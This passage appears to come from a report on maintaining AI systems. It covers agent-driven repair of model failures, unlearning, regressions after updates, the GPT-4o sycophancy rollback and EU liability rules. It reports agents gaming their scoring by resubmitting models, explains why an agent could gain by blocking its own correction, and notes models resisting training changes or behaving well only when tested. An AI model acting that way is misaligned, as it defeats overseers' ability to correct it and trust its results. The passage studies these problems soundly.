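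To check for side effects, the researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a repair if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the original model's interval. This rule is looser than a one-point limit. On a 500-question test, for example, a model that scored 70% before the repair could lose nearly eight points without the repair being rejected.

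The best repair for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The repairs worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in almost all simulated conversations. They didn't eliminate the bad behaviour. In two runs on flattering agreement, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

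Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best repair beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. The agents had an advantage, because each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

In a trial closer to real maintenance, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's score in the simulated conversations to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72%. Repairing one failure can worsen another, so Claude Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless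 requests.

The researchers confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

The method needs a good test for each failure, so it can't find a fault that nobody has thought to measure. The study also didn't check whether the repairs survive heavy further training on other tasks, which a deployed model is likely to receive.

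### Whether unlearned material stays removed

Sometimes the fault is that a model contains information it shouldn't, such as a customer's address or how to grow a dangerous virus. Unlearning usually trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material while keeping its performance on everything else. A model trained this way can stop giving out the information but still store it.

Researchers test whether knowledge has been removed from a model or only hidden by trying to bring it back. Suppose engineers remove 100 facts from a model and then retrain it on 50 of them. If the model also recovers the other 50, which were not in the retraining data, the removal had only hidden them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Deeb and Roger ran this kind of test on leading methods and recovered more than 88% of the knowledge. Retraining on harmless,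 unrelated tasks can also undo the removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a case in which ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities.

Even storing the weights in less memory can bring back unlearned material. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the supplier then rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the repair is lost. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that unlearned models generally retained more of the material when each weight was stored in four bits rather than eight. The method in *TULIP* (2026) also stayed effective at eight bits but was weaker at four. The effect varies with the material. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to four bits raised a measure of retained news from 19.4 to 28.8, but the same measure for books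 fell.

Some recent methods remove material more durably. *RepSelect* (2026) removed hazardous biology from a Llama model, and neither rounding the model's weights nor retraining it on harmless text raised the probability of the right answers by more than 0.1 percentage points. Retraining on the hazardous subject was a stronger attack. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) removed nudity from an image generator, and briefly training the generator on 349 nude pictures raised its score for unsafe images only from 0.276% to 0.375%. The inventors of each method ran these tests themselves. The image test stopped at 30 training steps, and a determined attacker could train for longer.

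A fair test also needs a comparison, because any model can learn a subject with training. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving the same retraining to a model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model consistently relearns the material faster than the other model learns it, it probably kept traces of it.

Unlearning can also worsen a model's answers to harmless questions. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a model may learn to treat words from the removed material as a signal to perform badly. A model that has unlearned facts about a virus might then give a nurse a poor answer about vaccination because her question names the virus.

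How much these weaknesses matter depends on who holds the weights. A supplier that keeps the weights on its own servers can control further training and retest the model after each update or change of storage format. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so unlearning offers much weaker protection.

The dependable way to remove material is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Even then, engineers have to find every copy, and the new model may infer deleted facts from the remaining data. It will also answer many unrelated questions differently, including some that the old model got right.

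### Systems that might resist repair

All these repairs assume that the system doesn't work against them. *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) named that requirement. A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off, even if its goals give it a reason not to. It also doesn't deceive them, and it keeps the means of correction working.

An agent can have a reason to block a correction even without a will to survive. Suppose it earns one point for every refund claim it closes, and it wrongly closes many valid claims. Its expected score is 1,000 points if nobody interferes and 600 if someone corrects it. If it can predict the correction and block it, doing so raises its expected score by 400 points.

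The designers could award the agent 400 points whenever they correct it, so that it gains nothing by resisting. But the agent would also gain nothing by maintaining the off switch, and might let the switch break to save effort. If the designers mistakenly award 500 points, the agent does best by provoking a correction. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

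Today's language models don't add up points in this way when they answer a customer, so the argument applies to them only loosely. In experiments, however, models have acted to avoid being changed by training. A model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being trained or tested could pass every acceptance test for a repair and still have the fault when deployed. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore also rejected any repair that made a model more likely to notice that it was being tested.

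## How often an update breaks what worked before

An update often corrects some of a model's answers and makes others wrong. Engineers call it a regression when behaviour that was right before an update is wrong after it. If a supplier publishes only each version's average accuracy, its customers have to discover the regressions themselves.

### What a better average hides

Suppose the retailer tests two versions of its assistant on the same 1,000 questions. The old version answers 800 correctly. The new version gets 60 of those wrong but correctly answers 110 questions that the old one got wrong.

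| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 |

If an update fixes 110 answers on a 1,000-question test and breaks 60 that were correct, accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, which reflects only the net gain of 50. Accuracy would also be 85% if the update had fixed 50 answers and broken none, or fixed 200 and broken 150.

Each of the 60 lost answers is a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divide the number of negative flips by all the cases, which gives 60/1,000, or 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases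 that the old version got right, which gives 60/800, or 7.5%.

Negative flips, the problems that the old version solved and the new one gets wrong, can be counted as a share of all problems or of only those the old version solved. The choice matters most when the old version was poor. When Echterhoff and colleagues replaced Phi 1, a small Microsoft language model, with Phi 1.5, negative flips made up 2% of a set of school mathematics problems. But Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the set, so Phi 1.5 failed about 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved.

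Breaking a correct answer can also do more harm than fixing a wrong one does good. If the assistant has always been right about warranties, the shop's staff have probably stopped checking its answers about them, so they will miss its new mistakes. They were already correcting by hand the mistakes that the update fixed.

### From retrained classifiers to language models

Xie and colleagues found that retraining a model breaks some answers even when the training data stays the same. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights, for tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Then they repeated the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Over seven tasks, average accuracy was almost the same (84.6% and 84.1%), yet 4.3% of all cases were negative flips, which the first model got right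 and the second got wrong. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy to 86.1% but still produced negative flips in 4.6% of cases. An owner who retrains a model every month therefore risks breaking some answers each time, even if the new data adds nothing useful.

Echterhoff and colleagues extended the measurement to larger language models, retraining an adapter for each new version. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy at choosing the most plausible ending for a passage rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, but about a tenth of all answers went from right to wrong (negative flips) and another tenth from wrong to right. Negative flips were rarer when the new model was much better than the old one. Phi 2 was eight points more accurate than Phi 1.5 on the same task, and only 3.1% of answers were negative flips.

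The most recent of the three studies, which Sheng and Lu published in August 2026, covers five updates within families of openly available models with seven to nine billion weights. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that each update made wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | GPQA (multiple choice) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
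|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

All 30 of these comparisons had negative flips, although average accuracy rose in 29 of them. It fell by 0.6 points in the other, Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro.

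The highest rates partly reflect luck. The models scored close to the 25% that guessing would achieve on GPQA, and a lucky guess counts as an answer that worked, even though the next version will often get that question wrong. Updates broke much less where the old model was strong. Qwen 3 got 31 wrong of the 1,196 school mathematics problems that Qwen 2.5 had solved. The rates may not apply to the large models behind today's commercial assistants, because Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen 3's step-by-step reasoning mode and tested no model newer than April 2025.

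Each model in the study answered each question once, with randomness switched off. A live assistant's answers vary, so some apparent regressions are due to chance. If a version has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, comparing two runs of that same version will show negative flips in about 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1). The retailer needs to ask each question several times and compare the old version with itself to learn how many flips are due to chance. Sheng and Lu cite a 2026 paper by Cacioli that also argues for repeated sampling.

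### Whether anything predicts the broken answers

If the retailer could tell which answers an update had probably broken, it could send those questions to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that software could compute while the model answers. The simplest candidate is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much less probability the old model assigns to the new model's answer. The researchers tested whether each comparison improved on confidence alone.

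No signal was best for every task or every update. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for school mathematics. Comparing the versions helped more often with harder mathematics and code. Sheng and Lu suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer depends on a single decision, while a model can write a program fluently and confidently throughout and still have it fail because of one line. Combining several comparisons rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

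Even the good results depend on knowing which questions the old model answered correctly, information that a live system lacks. On MMLU-Pro, confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on those questions alone, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions, where 0.5 is guessing. Low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong, and nobody can separate these from the questions the update broke without an answer key.

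Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In three tests, signals that compared the two versions caught between 27% and 31% of the negative flips. Overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one test, stayed level in another and rose by 1.8 points, or about three programs out of 164, in the third. The benefit was small because only the new model had been right on some of the cases sent back. If the retailer sent back 100 of its 1,000 questions, it might recover 20 of the 60 lost answers but lose 25 of the 110 gains.

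A working system would probably do worse, since the researchers chose the signals after seeing the results. It would also have to keep both versions running. The retailer could not compute most of these signals for a model it rents, because they depend on internal values that closed services don't expose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Counting flips requires a set of questions with right answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, a behaviour its release process did not specifically test for. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

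OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

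In an invented example of how this can happen, a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone. If the ratings count for 40% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Results were generally good on the standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Like the CrowdStrike file, the update passed because no test checked for its flaw. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

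Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*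 (2025). The first people to receive the update had used it for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In that first statement, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to late on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account of 2 May, the company attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and called this an early assessment.

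OpenAI also announced new release rules:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the user comparisons look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process, and hands-on testing carries more weight.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
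- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one beforehand because it expected users to notice little difference.

Both accounts come from OpenAI and contain no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was. The effect of the new power to block a release depends on how the company treats mild doubts. The testers had not predicted flattery, and a company would release very few updates if it blocked every one that someone found slightly odd.

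### What it costs to prevent regressions

Developers can train a new version to agree with the old one where the old one was right. Xie and colleagues added a training penalty for negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The penalty grew with the distance between the two models' probabilities. In the update to a larger BERT, this cut negative flips by 36% on average, and accuracy rose by more than a point. But in an update that changed little besides the random seed, the method increased negative flips on two of the seven tasks.

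Echterhoff and colleagues built the same idea into an adapter. They start with the new model's adapter and train it further on the same task. Training pulls the adapter towards the new model wherever the adapter predicts the next word correctly, and towards the old model wherever it is wrong. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced negative flips in the passage-ending task from 10.3% of cases to 6.1%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. Part of the rise may be due to the extra training.

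Making a new model agree with the old one is a worse trade-off when the old model performed poorly. On the mathematics problems that Phi 1 had mostly failed, the compatibility adapter removed only 2% of the negative flips and lowered the new model's accuracy from 30% to 27%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that a new model could inherit the old one's biases in this way.

An image search service's index, like the assistant's index of refund pages, holds numbers that only one model can match, so changing the model means rebuilding the index. Developers can avoid this by training the new model to produce numbers comparable with the old ones. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained under such constraints often perform worse than models trained freely. The paper's own method uses the outputs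 of freely trained models, but those outputs take more storage as the number of categories grows.

Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how much harm a broken answer does. Suppose a constrained version of the retailer's assistant would break 30 answers and fix 70, for an accuracy of 84%, while the unconstrained one would break 60 and fix 110, for an accuracy of 85%. The constrained version breaks 30 fewer answers but also fixes 40 fewer, so it is the better choice if a broken answer does more than 40/30, or about 1.33, times as much harm as a fixed answer does good.

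An alternative, which doesn't require the old model, is to train several new models and combine their answers by vote. Xie and colleagues found that a vote among five models cut negative flips by 56% when the old and new models were of the same type, but by only 21% when the new ones were larger. The vote evens out chance differences between training runs, which cause many of the flips. But it requires running five models for every answer, which few owners of a large language model could afford.

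The retailer can't retrain a model it rents, but it can keep a regression suite, a set of cases that the old version handles correctly and every new version must handle too. The suite has to be large enough to catch failures. If an update breaks 7.5% of the answers that used to be right, a random suite of 20 such answers has a 21% chance of including none of the broken ones, while a suite of 100 will almost certainly include some. Someone also has to write the correct answers and revise them when the refund policy changes, or the suite will reject a version that correctly follows the new policy.

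A release gate is a rule for deciding from the test results whether to release a new version. One such rule rejects any version that breaks a single answer in the suite, which is too strict for a model whose answers vary somewhat at random. If the assistant answered each of 100 questions correctly 90% of the time, and the retailer asked each question once, the gate would almost certainly reject an exact copy of the old version. It would also delay the 110 corrected answers while engineers worked on the 60 broken ones. A more practical gate could reject any version with a confirmed loss on a short list of critical cases, such as keeping another customer's address private, and set a limit on the flip rate for everything else.

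### When users can't tell what changed

Even a version that passes a sensible gate will answer some questions differently, and its users may not know why. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity. He describes a doctor who uses a diagnostic system for two patients who are alike in every relevant way, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor has no way to find out what changed. The same thing can happen on a single day if the doctor works at two hospitals that update their copies separately.

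A doctor who can't see how a system reaches its answers is already unsure what to do when one differs from her own judgment. After an update, she also has to decide what to make of answers that differ from the system's earlier ones.

People who use such a system regularly learn when to rely on it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In the 1,000-case example, a doctor using the old version might learn to recognise the 200 cases it fails on. She accepts its answers on the other 800 and handles the 200 herself, getting 180 right, so together they get 98% right. The new version fails on only 150 cases, but 60 of them are among the 800 she trusts. Until she notices, she still handles the same 200 cases herself, and together they get 740 + 180 right, or 92%. Once she can recognise all 150 of the new version's failures and handles them with the same 90% success rate, the figure rises to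 98.5%.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on teams of people and AI systems, published in 2019. According to Hatherley, updates disrupted users' sense of what the system could do, and the teams' performance fell sharply, then returned to its earlier level as people adjusted. Under continuous updating, though, the next version may arrive before users have adjusted to the last one. Users may also not know that they need to adjust, because many suppliers disclose little about changes to existing versions, which makes silent updates possible.

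If suppliers announced every change, busy users would stop reading the notices. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) propose telling users only about changes above a threshold. The supplier chooses a set of measurements when it first deploys the system and repeats them after each update. It then calculates how far the new results are from the original ones, for instance by adding up the differences, and informs users if that distance exceeds the threshold.

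Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. After eight months, new software in the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, and the supplier retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves a little, and the change stays within what the original assessment allowed, so EU law doesn't require a new assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The doctors have no time to read a technical report, so Ferrario and Hatherley would put a short notice on their screens saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and give auditors the full record.

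The proposal depends heavily on what the supplier measures. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, false alarms fall from 10% to 9%, and the share of elderly patients the system would transfer rises from 30% to 38%. The differences add up to ten percentage points, above a threshold of five. If the supplier had measured only accuracy and false alarms, the total would be two points and the doctors would not be told. Because averages hide negative flips, the supplier would also need to measure the negative flip rate.

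The rule can also produce repeated notices because it compares each version with the one first deployed. Once the system differs from that version by more than the threshold, every later update triggers a notice unless it brings the system back within the threshold or the supplier resets the baseline. Ferrario and Hatherley haven't tested the rule on real users, and they leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to each field.

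Their example shows why a supplier's decision about whether to announce a change needs a record. A junior doctor who doesn't know about an update follows the system's advice to wait, and an elderly patient who should have gone to a specialist centre gets worse. The supplier can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can prove that the doctor knew what had changed four days earlier. Under the proposed rule, the supplier must either show that it sent a notice that the hospital acknowledged, or answer for its decision that the change was too small to mention.

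## Who must maintain an AI system, and for how long

A rule about announcing updates is useful only while someone is still making updates. The supplier of an AI system usually has the weights, the training data, the tests and the keys used to sign updates, so it can repair a fault once and send the correction to every customer. But it gains little from repairing a product it no longer sells. The owner is harmed when the product fails, but often has none of what is needed to repair it.

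Suppliers can reasonably argue that they have to stop maintaining a system at some point. Engineers who look after a ten-year-old model can't spend that time on a safer new one, and a customer who wants 20 years of support could offer to pay for it. But this argument holds only if buyers can tell, on the day of purchase, how long a product will stay safe. It also leaves out people who never bought anything, such as a patient whose hospital relies on an old risk score.

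Even a rich and powerful owner can lack the means to repair what it owns. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2023 that the American military depended heavily on contractors to maintain its F-35 fighter jets and lacked technical data it needed to do more of the work itself. A shop that rents a language model is in a much weaker position to repair it.

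Three EU laws now divide the responsibility. The AI Act makes suppliers of high-risk systems explain what maintenance their systems need and act when a system doesn't comply with the rules. The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers fix security holes for years after a sale, and the Product Liability Directive makes them compensate people whom a defective product injures.

### What the AI Act requires after sale

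The European Commission's *Article 13*, a copy of the text in force since July 2026, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its expected lifetime, the computing resources it needs, and any necessary maintenance, including software updates and how often it is due. The vendor of a hiring system might write that the system should last five years and needs retraining every 12 months. The article sets no minimum lifetime, and it requires the vendor to describe the maintenance but not to carry it out. Its main benefit is that customers can compare these statements before they buy.

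The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

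This duty can apply to a model that nobody has changed. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to stay suitably accurate throughout their lives, so one that has drifted badly may no longer comply. The provider may disable the system instead of retraining it, and for an old product with few customers this will often be the cheapest option. Disabling a faulty hiring system, for example, would protect job applicants but leave the customer without the system it paid for.

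The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, on how it interacts with other AI systems. A vendor that followed this rule might discover that its new risk scores had disrupted another vendor's alarm, as in CERRE's hospital example. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

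Most of these duties don't apply yet. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it postponed Articles 13 and 20 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules. The delay doesn't cover Article 72, so it took effect on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until the 2027 and 2028 dates, so Article 72 applies to almost nothing for now.

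The transition rules may also discourage maintenance. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the rules start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, but has no end date for other systems. A vendor with a mediocre hiring system might therefore put off a major improvement, because it would bring the whole system under the Act.

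### Security support under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, including the remote computing that a device depends on. It mostly doesn't cover models that customers only rent over the internet. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities in each new product for a support period that reflects how long people are expected to use it. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter.

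The five-year support period is a minimum, so a manufacturer whose product normally lasts nine years can't simply choose five. It has to consider what users reasonably expect and record its reasons for the period it chooses. It must tell buyers the month and year in which support will end and, where technically feasible, show them a notice when that date arrives. Security updates are free for consumers. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later, so the owner of an old device can still install the last updates released for it.

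Manufacturers must also deliver security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible, so that owners can fix a vulnerability without accepting new features. This works for ordinary programs, and for AI systems when the repair is a filter or a change to the serving code. It may not be possible when the repair needs new weights, because retraining a model to resist one attack can alter its answers to harmless questions. An update meant only as a security fix could therefore still break things that customers rely on.

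Another provision of the Act weakens the position of owners who want to keep an old version. A manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software may fix vulnerabilities in the newest version only, provided that users of earlier versions can upgrade for free and don't have to pay to adapt their equipment. A business that has tested a particular model for its own work would still have to repeat the tests, and the Act doesn't clearly count that as a cost of adapting equipment.

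The Act covers security but not accuracy. A phrase that lets strangers control a device could well count as a vulnerability, but a gradual decline in a model's ability to recognise furniture does not, and the Act doesn't oblige anyone to retrain the model.

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller report is due within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties cover products sold before the rest of the Act applies, but the duty to repair generally doesn't, so a company may have to report attacks on a product it sold in 2024 without the Act requiring it to fix the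 vulnerability.

The timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists further technical standards as due on 30 October 2027, only six weeks before manufacturers must comply in full.

### Paying for harmful and missing updates

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. It expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

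A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after sale. But a product isn't defective merely because its maker later releases a better one or a better update.

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, including an update, or from the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety", as long as the matter is within the manufacturer's control. A company therefore can't use the defence if it sells a safe product and makes it defective with an update two years later, or lets it become dangerous by not updating it.

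The second defence, in Article 11(1)(e), protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal commentary, says that manufacturers lose this defence when the defect comes from software or a missing update. The law's text doesn't support that reading, because Article 11(2) limits only the defence in Article 11(1)(c). Article 18 does let countries remove the defence in Article 11(1)(e), in some cases only for specific kinds of product and for reasons of public interest.

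The difference matters a great deal for trained models, whose faults are hard to find before release. A manufacturer might argue that no known test would have revealed a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. But the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what this manufacturer knew, and it covers knowledge available at any time while the product is under the manufacturer's control. Once researchers publish the fault, a company that can still send updates will probably lose the defence.

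"Control" has an unusually wide meaning here that includes the ability to supply updates, so a manufacturer probably can't escape liability by announcing that it has stopped supplying them. However, the Directive doesn't say how many years of updates safety requires, and a court might decide that an announced end date lowered what buyers were entitled to expect. According to Prighter's *Recital 31*, which reproduces part of the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, lawmakers meant the two laws to work together, and a manufacturer could be liable under the Directive if a lack of security updates causes damage.

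Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. A patient injured because of a defective sepsis alarm could claim, but the retailer whose assistant promises 60-day refunds can't use the Directive to recover its losses from the model's developer.

EU countries have to write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. By June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company, but the courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they could.

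### A home robot whose updates stop after four years

A hypothetical home robot illustrates where the three laws overlap and where they leave gaps. The robot carries laundry, loads the dishwasher, and uses a trained model to recognise people and furniture. Its manufacturer begins selling it in September 2028 and promises four years of updates, although households can expect to use it for nine.

The AI Act's articles on maintenance don't apply to this robot because in July 2026 the EU moved machinery to a list of products that the Act mostly leaves to their own safety laws. The Commission must instead add requirements reflecting Articles 13 and 72 to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It doesn't have to include Article 20, though EU product laws normally contain a similar duty to correct or recall products. If the robot's AI counts as high-risk, its buyers should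 therefore get a stated lifetime and a maintenance schedule.

The promise of four years of support violates the Cyber Resilience Act. The support period should be about nine years, and no argument about expected use could reduce it to less than five. The table shows what might happen in 2034, two years after the last update.

| Event in 2034 | Must the manufacturer repair it? | Would it owe compensation? |
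|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses a published security hole to swing the robot's arm, which breaks the owner's wrist | Yes, under the Cyber Resilience Act | Very probably, because a security update was missing |
| The robot fails to recognise a new type of glass door and knocks it onto a child | Not under the Cyber Resilience Act; possibly under the machinery rules | Possibly, if people were entitled to expect the robot to cope with such doors |
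| The final update, from 2032, makes the gripper close too hard and crushes a finger | Probably, under the machinery rules | Very probably, because the manufacturer supplied the update |
| The robot can't work a new dishwasher and stands idle | Not under these laws | No, because nobody is hurt |

The owner with the broken wrist would have a fairly strong claim. If she shows that the robot broke mandatory security rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume it was defective, and the manufacturer then has to prove otherwise. Neither the intruder's part in the accident nor a clause in the sales contract reduces what the manufacturer owes her. But if she had switched off automatic updates and ignored a warning about the security hole, the court might reduce her compensation or refuse it.

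The glass door case is harder, because the robot still works as it did when it was new. The child's family can't win just by showing that the latest robot recognises such doors. They would have to argue that an update was necessary for safety and that the manufacturer could have supplied it. No EU court has yet ruled on whether a manufacturer must retrain a model because the world has changed.

The owner of the idle robot might have a stronger claim against the shop that sold it. EU consumer law requires sellers of goods with digital parts to provide the updates that keep the goods working as the contract promised, for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect. But the contract may well not cover using the robot with a new dishwasher from another company.

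All claims under the Directive end ten years after the individual robot went on the market, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. If a robot sold in September 2028 hurt somebody in 2039, the manufacturer would owe nothing under this law.

### What the last years cost

Support has a large fixed cost. Whether 50,000 robots remain in use or 500, the manufacturer needs engineers who understand the old model, a few working robots to test on, the stored weights and training data, and regression tests. A small correction can also require a lot of computing, as did the industrial patch that Rajbahadur and colleagues described.

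Suppose supporting the home robot costs €300,000 a year. With 50,000 in use, that is €6 for each. With 2,000 in use, it is €150. Suppose also that, without updates, one robot in 10,000 injures somebody each year, that each injury costs the manufacturer €100,000 in compensation, and that updates would prevent them all. The manufacturer then avoids €10 of liability a year for every robot in use, and the updates pay for themselves only while more than

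300,000 / 10 = 30,000

robots remain. With 50,000 in use, the manufacturer saves €500,000 by spending €300,000. With 20,000 in use, it would save money by stopping the updates and paying for two injuries a year. Liability alone therefore protects the owners of common products better than the owners of rare ones, and it protects nobody once the ten years are over. A minimum support period fills part of this gap because it doesn't depend on how many units survive.

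One objection to longer support is that it makes products more expensive and may drive small manufacturers out of the market. In this example, five more years of support cost €1.5 million. That is a modest €30 per robot for a manufacturer that sells 50,000, but €1,500 per robot for a start-up that sells 1,000. The start-up could reduce this cost by using a standard model that another company maintains for many customers, but its robot would then depend on that company's plans.

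Such dependence is a serious weakness in AI products, because suppliers retire models far sooner than people replace household machines. If each model lasted 18 months, as on Microsoft's service, a robot that has to work for nine years would need six models in succession, each with its own regressions. The Cyber Resilience Act allows manufacturers to consider the support periods of such outside components when they set their own, but the five-year minimum still applies. A careful manufacturer would get a contract that lasts as long as the robot, or keep its own copy of the model's weights.

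It would also put the money aside early. If the manufacturer saved €54 from each sale, it could pay for all nine years even if sales collapsed in the third. The fund would have to be legally separate from the manufacturer, or creditors could take it if the company went bankrupt.

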